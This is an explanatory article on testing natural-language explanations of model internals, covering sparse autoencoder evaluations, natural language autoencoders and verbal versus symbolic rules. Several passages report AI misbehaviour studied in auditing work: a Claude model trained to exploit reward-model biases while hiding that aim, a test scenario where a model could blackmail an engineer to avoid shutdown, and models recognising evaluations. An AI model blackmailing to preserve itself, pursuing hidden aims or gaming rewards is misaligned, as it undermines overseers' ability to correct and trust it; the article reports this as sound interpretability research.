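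Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of the evaluations, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. A score means little without its baseline. An increase from a baseline of 0.87 to 0.90 removes about 23 percent of the remaining errors, a much less impressive result than 90 percent accuracy. The label comparison also comes from a single run, so the 0.03 gap could be partly chance.

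### Making the tests harder to pass

The most direct fix is to test inputs on which rival descriptions disagree, such as "2001" by itself for the neuron labelled "years 2000 and 2001", or "major changes" for the one labelled "minor changes". A tester can ask a language model for several descriptions that fit the same examples and then write inputs that separate them. This test is harder to pass than a random sample, but it covers only the alternatives that someone proposed. Sampling words that the description covers can also miss errors. If the description is wrong about 5 percent of those words, a sample of 20 will miss all the errors about 36 percent of the time.

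Few studies test what a description implies about the model's output. In their survey, Feldhus and Kopf list eleven studies that scored descriptions by simulating activations and three that intervened on the model. They call for more causal evaluation and point out that simulation relies on another opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulating model's skill at matching patterns.

The result of a causal test can depend on which autoencoder produced the feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared 474 pairs of features, each pair for the same token in two autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, and counted the layers in which each feature was necessary for the model's output. The two counts agreed to within two layers for 93 percent of tokens from code and mathematics, but for only 29 percent of function words such as "the". A feature for the same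 word can be necessary in one autoencoder and redundant in the other. This is probably because several features can be involved in processing a common word, and each autoencoder divides that role among them differently. A claim that a feature causes some behaviour should therefore hold in more than one autoencoder before anyone treats it as a fact about the model.

Some researchers test features without describing them first, because a low score for a description can mean either that the feature has no clear meaning or that the language model described it poorly. EleutherAI's *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* adapts existing tests so that they need no written description, and compares the results with human judgements. In one such test, a language model is shown several texts that activate a feature and one that does not, and is asked to pick the odd one out. This kind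 of test can show that a feature responds to something coherent but not that any particular description of it is true, so it complements tests of descriptions rather than replacing them.

*CE-Bench* (2025) combines two measures of how features respond to contrasting texts and subtracts a penalty related to how many features are active at once. Its researchers chose the size of the penalty to make the score agree as closely as possible with existing methods. This agreement makes the score a good substitute for those methods, but the score may also inherit their mistakes.

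Recent methods for writing explanations report several kinds of test together. *SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a language model on explanations for 5,000 features, then uses another 5,000 features to train it to prefer explanations that better match the features' activations. On 100 other features from Gemma 2 9B, its explanations scored an average of 41.1 on a test that generates text, 77.5 on a test of what activates the feature and 69.0 on a test of the feature's effect on the output. The tests, model and units differ from those in the audit of GPT-2 XL, so the figures are not comparable, though these results are much better than that audit might lead one to expect.

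Each score varied by at most four points across four training runs, but all four runs used the same 100 test features. If 69.0 is the percentage of features that passed, the choice of features alone gives it a standard error of about 4.6 points. The output test is probably the more informative of the last two, because the training rewarded explanations for matching activations and so was partly designed to produce good activation scores.

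## How much of what a model does is lost in words?

A true description can still leave out most of what a model does. Suppose "contains a link" correctly names one thing that makes a spam filter flag messages. The filter may also flag messages without links and respond slightly to exclamation marks, and the description covers neither. It may also add up tiny contributions from thousands of word combinations, which nobody could describe briefly.

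The high-scoring explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons covered only half of the words that made the neurons fire, and the SASC paper acknowledges that its method describes only a module's strongest responses. Content that can't be described briefly is harder to measure, because nobody has a full list of what an activation contains.

### Into words and back

The most direct measurement so far, which needs no such list, turns an activation into text, turns the text back into an activation, and checks how much of the original is recovered. An activation here is all the numbers that one layer computes at one token, not the value of one neuron. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published this method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and applied it to three of the company's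 Claude models.

An NLA consists of two additional copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes four or five short passages. The *reconstructor* ends at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the text and produces a new list of numbers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the two copies together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which adjusts its parameters to reduce the error between its output and the original activation. The verbalizer's words can't be adjusted in small numerical steps, so it learns by reinforcement learning. A description earns a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like the ones that earned high rewards.

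The procedure doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two copies could develop a code that only the reconstructor can decode. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Two additions to the procedure keep the text in English.

One is a *warm start*. The researchers cut off ordinary texts at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. Without this stage the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.

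The other is a penalty for drifting away from the style of the summaries. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

D = Σ p(w) × log(p(w) / q(w))

Here q(w) is the probability that the verbalizer gave the next word w after the warm start, p(w) is the probability it gives now, and the sum runs over all words. Suppose there are only two candidates, and the warm-started verbalizer gave "rabbit" a probability of 0.9 and a meaningless string 0.1. If training swaps these probabilities, D is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 1.76. If nothing changes, D is 0. A private code therefore has to improve the reconstruction enough to make up for the penalty. Even with the penalty, the quality of the text declined steadily during training.

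### The fraction of variance explained

The researchers report how much of an activation survives the round trip as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average error of the rebuilt activations) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

The error is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. If an activation had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1), and the reconstructor returned (1, 4, 2), the error would be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the mean activation were (1, 2, 1), guessing the mean would give an error of 1 + 9 + 0 = 10, so the FVE would be 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and a reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the mean would score 0.

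The FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs for the three Claude models. Hugging Face's *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* gives an FVE of 0.752 for a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5 7B, measured on the mix of chats and web text from the NLA's training.

The 20 to 40 percent loss seems to reflect when the researchers stopped training, rather than how much of what these models represent cannot be put into words. The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in training added about the same amount. The verbalizer may also leave out something it could have written, and the reconstructor may misread the text.

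The FVE could also overstate what a human reader learns. If a description mentions a Korean royal court, the reconstructor can fill in features that usually accompany such texts, such as a formal style, even if the description leaves them out. The FVE also weighs content by its share of the variance, not its importance. If a model represents "this is a test" with a small change in its activations, the verbalizer could omit it while barely lowering the score.

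Each NLA also reads only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network for the models above, so the score doesn't cover anything the model represents only in other layers. The researchers also rescale every activation to the same length before training, so the score doesn't reflect whatever that length encodes.

To check whether the text contained a private code, the researchers changed it before giving it to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing it, shuffling its passages or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. The full text can run to nearly 500 tokens, and summarizing it in two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially. This is some of the best evidence that activations hold content that can't be put briefly. Removing contradictions from the text also lowered the FVE substantially. Perhaps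 several incompatible guesses from the verbalizer convey information that one consistent statement would not.

### A rhyme and a wrong language

The researchers used the text mainly to form hypotheses, which they then checked by other means. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote that line, the verbalizer's text already referred repeatedly to a rabbit as the likely ending.

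To test whether this plan affected the rhyme, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and they added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd.

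In another case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in a different language. The researchers examined five such conversations, with answers in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the verbalizer's text referred to that language well before the model used it, and almost never referred to other foreign languages. In the Russian case, these references began before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

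The pattern suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's "real" native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found some.

The text also contains many false details. In the rhyme example, it included a line about wearing a white jacket that isn't in the prompt. When the researchers checked claims about the input text, broad themes were right more often than specific details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

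Omissions are harder to notice, but one test revealed some. In a simulated scenario, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The researchers ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens of each response, which revealed this suspicion less often than simply reading the response did. Sampling explains part of the gap, but the verbalizer's text did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where the model wrote it. Running the verbalizer on every token would be more thorough, but it takes too much compute to be practical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

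### Finding a hidden aim

The researchers also tested whether NLAs help an auditor. An AI agent had to discover the aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models while hiding that it was doing so. In the test described earlier, introspection adapters identified 16 of 52 planted behaviours in this kind of model but never the aim behind them. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded in 12 to 15 percent of attempts without access to the target's training data. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3 percent, even with other tools for reading the model's internals.

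NLAs therefore helped, although the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in recipes, to the cause the habits shared, and did not significantly increase the number of habits found. When the agents could search only the earlier part of the training data, which contained documents about the biases, searching worked well alone and NLAs added nothing.

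The choice of layer also favoured this NLA. The researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same kind of model had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

### Text that identifies without explaining

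*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstructing an activation well from a text doesn't show that the text is true, because the reconstructor needs only enough information to tell which activation the text refers to. In one invented example, the text links an activation to apologetic words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently.

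The part about the words identifies the activation, and the part about softening bad news describes what the activation does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, deleting the second leaves the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only as much as the new words change the rebuilt activation. A false account that leads to almost the same activation would score about as well as a true one.

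They contrast this with an intervention on Claude Haiku 3.5. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a feature for Texas before answering "Austin". When researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This test could have refuted the explanation, because the answer would probably not have changed this way if the feature had not played the role the explanation gave it.

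An older result from a closely related system supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that explanations from a system by Chalnev could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. Yet linear probes, simple classifiers fitted directly to the activations, were better than Chalnev's system at classifying the same activations. The explanations were therefore a worse source of information about what the activations contained.

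Fraser-Taliente and colleagues partly anticipated the problem and tested whether the reconstructor can distinguish true claims from false ones. They deleted individual claims from the text and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, though the trend was noisy. Šekrst and Geld point out that deleting false claims related to the input also did more damage than deleting unrelated false claims. This would be expected if reconstruction depends on closeness to the right topic rather than on truth. The experiment tested only claims about the input text, not claims about what the model was doing with it.

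### Do the interventions answer the objection?

Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changes the rhyme, which looks like the same kind of test as replacing Texas with California. Šekrst and Geld accept that the words influence the model, but reply that the edit shows only that a word picks out a region of activations. The change in output shows what that region does, and the reconstruction score contributed nothing to that finding.

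Their reply is convincing about the score, but the rhyme experiment still supports the description. The text implied that the model had settled on an ending by the line break, and a change made only at that point altered the ending. The test would be stronger with a control, such as making the same edit at a token where the text mentions no plan, or editing one of the false claims, like the white jacket. If those edits changed the rhyme just as often, the added activation would be inserting a mouse wherever it was applied, regardless of what the model had planned.

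A second experiment provides some evidence against this. The system prompt rewarded even numbers, the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text made odd answers much more common, although the edit contained no odd number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured the model's belief about the situation. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the change may act like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. Either way, the state influences the choice, but the experiment cannot establish whether it should be called a belief.

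In the wrong-language case, the text led the researchers to predict a particular fault in the model's training data. The prediction could have been wrong, so finding the fault is good evidence that the text described a real tendency.

The researchers generally advise reading the text for recurring themes rather than single claims, and confirming anything important by another method. Šekrst and Geld think this works where other methods exist but fails where people most want to use NLAs, such as detecting deception or a hidden goal. Repetition is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same verbalizer wrote all the passages and could repeat a mistake.

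Awareness of being tested is the clearest example. Anthropic reports signs of it in the verbalizer's text on 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test, and in less than 1 percent of ordinary conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards this awareness, and tended to be rarer when prompts were more realistic. So the text tracks some difference between tests and ordinary use. However, Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would behave the same way. None of the experiments distinguishes that state from a belief that someone is testing the model.

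Šekrst and Geld propose putting identifying and characterising statements in separate fields, and marking characterising statements as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them. They also propose reporting the rate of false claims about the input as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims about the model's reasoning. These steps take little work compared with training an NLA. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also judges each claim separately, and scores explanations with an independent reconstructor as well as the one trained with the verbalizer.

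*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) introduces tests of whether NLAs reveal hidden knowledge, misleading hints and silent fabrications. All the scores improved early in training, but long training could make some of them worse. Extensions such as reading several layers and positions at once improved the scores and reduced the number of false claims.

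### Does each neuron have one main meaning?

Short descriptions of neurons would lose much less if most neurons had a single meaning. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who had worked on OpenAI's neuron explanations, argued in October 2026 that this is largely the case. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Another 7 percent have two jobs, according to the passages in *I Can See Everything*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

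Cammarata's main example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had long treated it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata thinks it responds to pointed, V-shaped outlines, since it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. He believes neurons acquire related responses during training, such as a language neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself".

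Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* compares two attempts by the same person to interpret neurons in GPT-2 XL. In 2023 he interpreted 1.7 percent of them, and he now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The sampling error of about four percentage points either way is too small to explain the increase, but he also used newer tools and may have applied a looser standard. Mowshowitz stresses that the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison.

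Neel Nanda, who leads research on model internals at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still have more than one meaning. He also doubts anyone can guarantee a complete account, because a neuron may play a different role in combination with others. Some OpenAI employees were far more enthusiastic. One described the essay as possibly a major moment in scientific history.

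Even if the 90 percent figure holds up, a short sentence may cover less than 90 percent of what these neurons do, because it leaves out the offshoots. A reader who knew only that a neuron responds to "iy" would not predict that it fires on "do it yourself", and a label broad enough to cover both would probably cover many words that don't activate the neuron. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and the technical paper had not appeared when these reports came out. The two-way test from the audit of GPT-2 XL would be a useful addition.

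### People who can state a rule but not apply it

Some of what a model does is lost even after someone has described it correctly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, the study of explanations for time series, tested separately whether people could state a rule and whether they could use it. A simulated AI sorted curves into two classes by whether one stretch contained a peak or a dip. The 200 participants saw each curve with shading over the stretch that supposedly mattered. In the less correct versions, the researchers shifted the shading partly off the right stretch. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 without, then described the rule in their own words.

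| Shading in the right place | Average accuracy | Stated the rule correctly | Of these, accuracy of at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 14 of 51 | 12 |
| 85% | 0.63 | 17 of 51 | 8 |
| 70% | 0.54 | 4 of 50 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.53 | 2 of 48 | 0 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. With fully correct shading, nearly everyone who could state the rule could also apply it. With shading that was 85 percent correct, 9 of the 17 who could state the rule could not apply it, possibly because the curves contained random peaks and dips about as large as the real ones, so a person who knew the rule could still apply it to the wrong peak or dip. The groups are small, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

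The opposite failure was also common. With fully correct shading, 23 people reached an accuracy of at least 0.8, but 9 of them described the wrong rule and 2 reported no pattern. These 11 people had learned something useful that they did not put into words, much like the fine-tuned GPT-3 that labelled strings correctly but could not state its rules.

The participants saw shaded curves, not sentences, so the study doesn't measure how well people apply a written rule. It does suggest that people are poor judges of their own understanding. Among those whose shading was only 55 percent correct, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although this group's predictions were barely better than guessing.

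## How do verbal rules compare with formulas and programs?

A symbolic rule, such as a formula or a program, can be applied without a person or language model to interpret it. But someone first has to express the regularity in terms a machine can compute, and for many regularities nobody knows how to do this.

### One regularity in three forms

Suppose a neuron fires on text that mentions certain years. A researcher could describe its behaviour in three ways:

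| Form | Rule |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The text mentions a year between 2000 and 2003 |
| Program | Return true if "2000", "2001", "2002" or "2003" appears in the text |
| Formula | 2000 ≤ y ≤ 2003, where y is the year mentioned |

A sentence is less exact than a formula or a program. "Between 2000 and 2003" covers four years if it includes the endpoints and two if it doesn't. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* uses this example, adopts the inclusive reading, and notes that explanations often need explanations of their own. The choice affects the explanation's score: if a neuron fires on all four years, recall is 1 with the endpoints included and 1/2 without them. The writer of a formula has to settle the matter by choosing between ≤ and <.

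The sentence covers the most cases, though. An interpreter can apply it to "the year before 2002", which the program judges correctly only by accident, and to "the year euro coins came into use", which the program misses. The program also wrongly accepts a mountain "2001 metres high". A programmer can add exceptions, but nobody can list every way of referring to a year. The formula is exact about numbers, but something else must first extract y from the text.

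Symbolic rules are easier to check than verbal ones. Anyone can run a program on a million texts and get the same answers. Formulas also allow proofs. For example, one can prove, without testing any numbers, that 2000 ≤ y ≤ 2003 and 1999 < y < 2004 agree on every whole number. With two verbal rules, one can only compare an interpreter's answers on a sample.

Cases that the rule's author never considered are harder to judge, such as a text that mentions the 2003/04 football season. The program accepts this text because it contains the string "2003". Two interpreters of the verbal rule may disagree about it, but each can consider the rule's purpose.

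A program is clearly better for rules about spelling. GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters within a token, so Huang and colleagues used a short program to check explanations about spelling.

### Joining several predicates

Many rules join several predicates, such as "contains a link, mentions a prize, sets a deadline, asks for payment and comes from a stranger". If an interpreter applies each predicate correctly 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will apply all five correctly about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). To reach 95 percent for all five, it would need to be about 99 percent accurate on each.

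The effect on the final answer depends on how the rule joins the predicates. If a rule requires all five and all five are true of a message, the interpreter reaches the right answer only when it makes no mistake, which happens 77 percent of the time. If exactly one is false, the interpreter reaches the wrong answer only when it misjudges that predicate and gets the other four right, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.95⁴, or about 4 percent.

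With a rule such as "an odd number of the five are true," any single mistake reverses the answer, whatever the message. Two mistakes cancel out, so the answer is right with probability ½ × (1 + 0.9⁵), or about 80 percent.

When a program combines the five judgements, any errors in the result come from the judgements themselves. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) separates errors in the judgements from errors in combining them. In one of its tasks, an image shows several handwritten 0s and 1s, and the question is whether the number of 1s is odd. A vision-language model (VLM), which processes images as well as text, first recognises the digits. Then either a language model applies the rule, which it receives in words, or a Boolean circuit computes it, using a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations compiled from the formula. The table gives percentages.

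| Digits in the image | All digits recognised | Right answer, rule applied by language model | Right answer, rule applied by circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.1 | 51.1 | 97.4 |
| 5 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 72.8 |
| 7 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 60.3 |

The language model applied this rule only about as well as guessing, which would be right about half the time, even when nearly all the digits it received were correct. The circuit's answers were right more often than the digits because misread digits can cancel out. With the true digits, the circuit made no errors.

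The language model was small (7 billion parameters), and current models would probably do much better. In this experiment, though, adding 29 billion parameters raised accuracy on five-digit images by only two percentage points. The gap also depends on the rule. When the task was to add two numbers, the circuit beat the language model by only 4 points on the smallest images.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the vision-language model to answer the odd-or-even question directly from images of three digits. It was 99.8 percent accurate on new images of three digits and 46.6 percent accurate on images of five, so it had learned something that works for three digits but isn't the rule. The formula works for any number of digits.

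### A sentence as the only parameter

Xiao, Bamler and colleagues (2024), in *Verbalized Machine Learning*, tested how far verbal rules can replace numerical ones. In their method, the only thing that changes during training is a text, and a language model with fixed parameters executes it. Most experiments used Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and 100 training examples. Training works as follows:

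1. The text begins as a bare statement of the task, such as predicting one number from another.
2. The language model reads the text and one input, and predicts the output. It does this for ten inputs.
3. The same model, now acting as the optimiser, reads the text, the inputs, its predictions and the true outputs. It writes a better text and explains the change.
4. The program repeats the last two steps with ten more examples.

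On data generated from y = 3x + 4 with random noise, the optimiser identified a straight-line relationship at the first step, and by step 15 the text contained y = 3.34x + 3.28. On data from y = 3x² + x + 2, it began with a straight line, then replaced it with 2.2x² + 1.8x + 0.6 because the line fitted badly. This method can change the formula itself, whereas ordinary training adjusts the numbers in a formula chosen beforehand.

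Xiao and colleagues compared the method with giving the language model all 100 examples and no rule. The mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between predictions and true values, was 0.12 with a learned text and 0.38 without one on the straight line. On the curve, it was 2.38 with a learned text and 62.96 without one.

The results varied a lot between runs. The researchers fitted the curve five times with each of four other language models. In 16 of the 20 runs the error was about 11 or less, but in the other four it was between 357 and 644. In one of those four runs, the text described a straight line throughout. In another, the optimiser had a nearly correct formula after one step but then made it so complicated that it failed outside the training range.

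The method also had trouble with inputs made of many numbers. On a task of separating two clusters of points, its average accuracy was 87 percent when each point had two coordinates and 56 percent when each had ten. Guessing would give 50 percent.

The clearest failure was on a sine wave, y = sin(x) + 2, with training data between −3 and 3. Even GPT-4o fitted a straight line. After the researchers added a one-sentence hint that the data looked periodic, GPT-4o found a good approximation, but Llama 3 still did badly. The table gives the mean squared errors.

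| Method | Inside the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.0073 | 0.5840 |
| Llama 3 with the hint | 0.7385 | 11.1735 |
| Llama 3 with the hint and a Python interpreter | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |

Always answering 2 would give an error of about 0.52 in both ranges, so Llama 3 with the hint did worse than a constant. This was partly because Llama 3 could compute sin(x) reliably only for x between about −2 and 2. With the Python interpreter, the text contained the right formula and the language model had a program compute it. The remaining error is about what rounding to two decimal places produces. The success came mostly from the formula, since the sentence around it did little more than introduce it.

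A language model can also misapply a rule it has stated correctly. In an experiment with arithmetic word problems, the learned instructions were correct after one step, but a small Llama model using them reached the right answer only about 91 percent of the time. Later versions added reminders to check the calculations, and accuracy rose to 98 percent.

In another test by Xiao and colleagues, paraphrasing a rule did little harm when the text specified the numbers. They wrote y = 3.34x + 3.28 in six ways, including a poem and a version in Literary Chinese, and Llama 3's predictions were accurate on average for all of them. Given only the description "a linear relationship with a positive slope", the model predicted a slope of about 1, far from the 3 in the data.

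### Drawings that need both

Bongard problems, which Mikhail Bongard published in 1970, allow direct comparison of language and programs. Each shows six drawings that share a property and six that lack it, and the solver has to state the rule. In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) first tested how well a model applies a rule by giving it the correct rule and five drawings from each group, then asking it to classify the remaining two.

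In the language condition, the model reasoned in words about each drawing. In the program condition, it wrote ten Python programs for each problem, with some numbers left open. For example, most people see at once the difference between "elongated" and "compact" shapes, but a program has to measure how close a shape is to a circle and compare the result with a threshold. A 15-step search chose the thresholds that best fitted the example drawings. The combined method used the programs if at least one classified 90 percent of the examples correctly, and language otherwise. The table gives the accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in percent.

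| Type of rule | Language | Programs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| General concepts | 90.4 | 85.8 | 91.9 |
| Number | 87.8 | 75.6 | 83.3 |
| Size | 97.2 | 93.1 | 95.8 |
| Sameness | 84.5 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Position in space | 74.4 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| All problems | 83.5 | 82.1 | 86.5 |

Language did better on general concepts, but also on number and size, so the results don't split neatly into conceptual and exact rules. Programs did better on sameness and position, which are easy to express as geometry. Langenfeld and colleagues explain the gap on number by noting that a program must divide each drawing into parts before it can count them, and that this step is hard to program.

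The advantage of programs also depends on how well the model writes them. GPT-4o did better with language than with programs on all five types of rule.

In the second test, the models had to find the rules themselves. The full system proposed 12 candidate rules per problem and checked each one with the combined method. With Claude, it solved 51 of 99 problems, compared with 44 for Claude alone and an average of 47 for people. With GPT-4o, it solved 31, compared with 24 for GPT-4o alone. Some of the gain may come from having 12 candidates to choose from. Langenfeld and colleagues report no results for a version that checked the candidates in language alone, so it is unclear how much the programs contributed.

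### Translating sentences into logic

If a program could reliably turn sentences into formulas, people could write rules in words and machines could execute them exactly. One obstacle is that a sentence may have several correct translations. *FOL-Proof* (2026) therefore counts a translation as faithful if it is logically equivalent to at least one admissible reading of the sentence. Both 2000 ≤ y ≤ 2003 and 2000 < y < 2003 are then faithful translations of "between 2000 and 2003", although only the first includes 2000 and 2003 themselves. A translation can therefore pass the test without matching the reading the author intended.

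Another obstacle is matching the things in a sentence to symbols consistently. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) identifies this problem, called *symbol grounding*, as a key difficulty. In a rule about spam, for instance, a translator has to decide whether "a stranger" and "someone not in the address book" are one variable or two.

That study measures a translation by counting the cases that both it and the correct formula accept. Suppose the rule is that an odd number of three digits are 1, and a language model translates it as "exactly one digit is 1". The correct formula accepts 001, 010, 100 and 111, and the translation accepts only the first three, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 3/4. The translation is wrong even though it agrees with the correct formula on seven of the eight possible inputs.

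Chen and colleagues tried the simplest approach, asking a language model for the formula in one attempt. They used the same small model as before and gave it five wordings of each rule. The table shows the share of answers that a compiler could turn into a circuit and how often those circuits agreed with the correct formula across all possible inputs.

| Rule | Usable formulas | Agreement with the correct formula |
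|---|---|---|
| Three digits contain an odd number of 1s | 100% | 80% |
| Objects of the same shape have the same colour | 80% | 45.3% |
| Traffic rules for a car | 100% | 50.7% |
| Sum of two three-digit numbers | 40% | 0.49% |

Only the first rule came close. The description of addition doesn't include carrying digits, so the model had to supply that step from its own knowledge and nearly always failed.

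Stronger systems that can revise their work do much better on suitable problems. *ASP-Bench* (Szeider, 2026) contains 128 problem descriptions to be translated into logic programs. One agent, which could run its programs and correct them using feedback from the solver (the software that executes them), solved all 128. These problems have definite solutions that a separate program can check, but a description of a neuron does not, so an agent translating one would have no comparable signal that its translation was wrong.

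Feedback from a solver is also limited, because a solver can certify what follows from a formula but not that the formula matches the original sentence. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a translation that changes > to <. The solver may correctly report that each version can be true, so its report would not reveal the error.

### Testing by running

The main argument for symbolic rules is that anyone can test them without a judge. A program that gives the wrong output on one input is wrong, regardless of how its wording is interpreted.

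LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, used this property to describe how people go wrong on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another. For each wrong answer, a language model edited a few lines of a correct program for the puzzle. The researchers kept an edited program only if it produced exactly the same wrong answer. In one puzzle, the correct rule selects the least common object, and a program that selects the rightmost object reproduced a common mistake. That program is correct on two of the three examples people saw and fails on the last.

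Here the language model proposes programs, and running them replaces the verifier. The search found matching programs for 49 percent of the human errors in the study, and about the same share of errors by AI models. Trying every possible single-line change explained only 26 percent of the errors in one part of the data. The remaining errors may follow rules that are far from the correct program, or no rule at all.

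Running a program does not show that it is the only one that fits. The search found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer. *Trace2ST* (2026) describes a similar limit in recovering the programs of industrial controllers from recordings of their inputs and outputs. Of 47 recovered programs, 43 reproduced the recording exactly, and average agreement on new recordings was 0.94. In an earlier trial, one program contained a timer of 1 second where the real one lasted 1.5 seconds, because the recording showed only that the timer lasted at least a certain time. A verbal rule could have hidden the error by saying "after a short delay", but the program had to contain a number, which one new recording could refute.

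Finding the exact rule is hard even when the rule is a logical formula rather than a sentence. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) tested a network that reads examples, each with 12 yes-or-no properties, and writes a logical rule such as "A and B, or C and not D". When the true rule had a single condition, the network recovered it exactly 99.5 percent of the time. When the rule had four alternatives with three conditions each, exact recovery fell to 24 percent, although the network's rules still predicted 85 to 100 percent of cases correctly. Twelve properties allow only 4,096 possible inputs, so a computer can check whether two rules agree on all of them. Measuring only prediction accuracy would have missed most of these failures.

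Symbolic rules can be run, which makes them easy to test, but they can also describe a task better than they describe the model. *J-Miner* (2026) extracts short executable scorecards from fine-tuned language models that classify text. The scorecards' fidelity to the models averaged 88.8 percent over six tasks, but scorecards fitted to the true labels instead of the models' outputs reached 88.7 percent. On the 281 test cases that the models got wrong, the scorecards reproduced 66 percent of the errors when fitted to the models and 64 percent when fitted to the true labels. Fitting to the models therefore captured very little that was specific to them.

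### Regularities without a known formula

Every neural network is already a formula, sometimes with billions of numbers in it. The advantage of verbal rules is that they can describe regularities for which nobody knows a formula short enough to read.

Xiao and colleagues used their method to have GPT-4o learn a verbal rule for telling pneumonia from healthy lungs in chest X-rays. Without any medical hints, it learned a rule based on features such as "visible opacities" and "uniform texture". With this rule, the model classified 74 percent of 100 test images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 48 percent when it was given the training images without a rule. A doctor can read such a rule and object to it, but expressing "uniform texture" as a calculation on pixels would take substantial research.

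However, a word like "uniform" leaves the calculation to the interpreter. If a verbal rule fails on an image, a defender can always reply that the texture was not uniform, and only another judge can settle the matter. Such rules are also limited by the interpreter's abilities, as with iPrompt's instruction about toxic compounds.

### Keeping both forms

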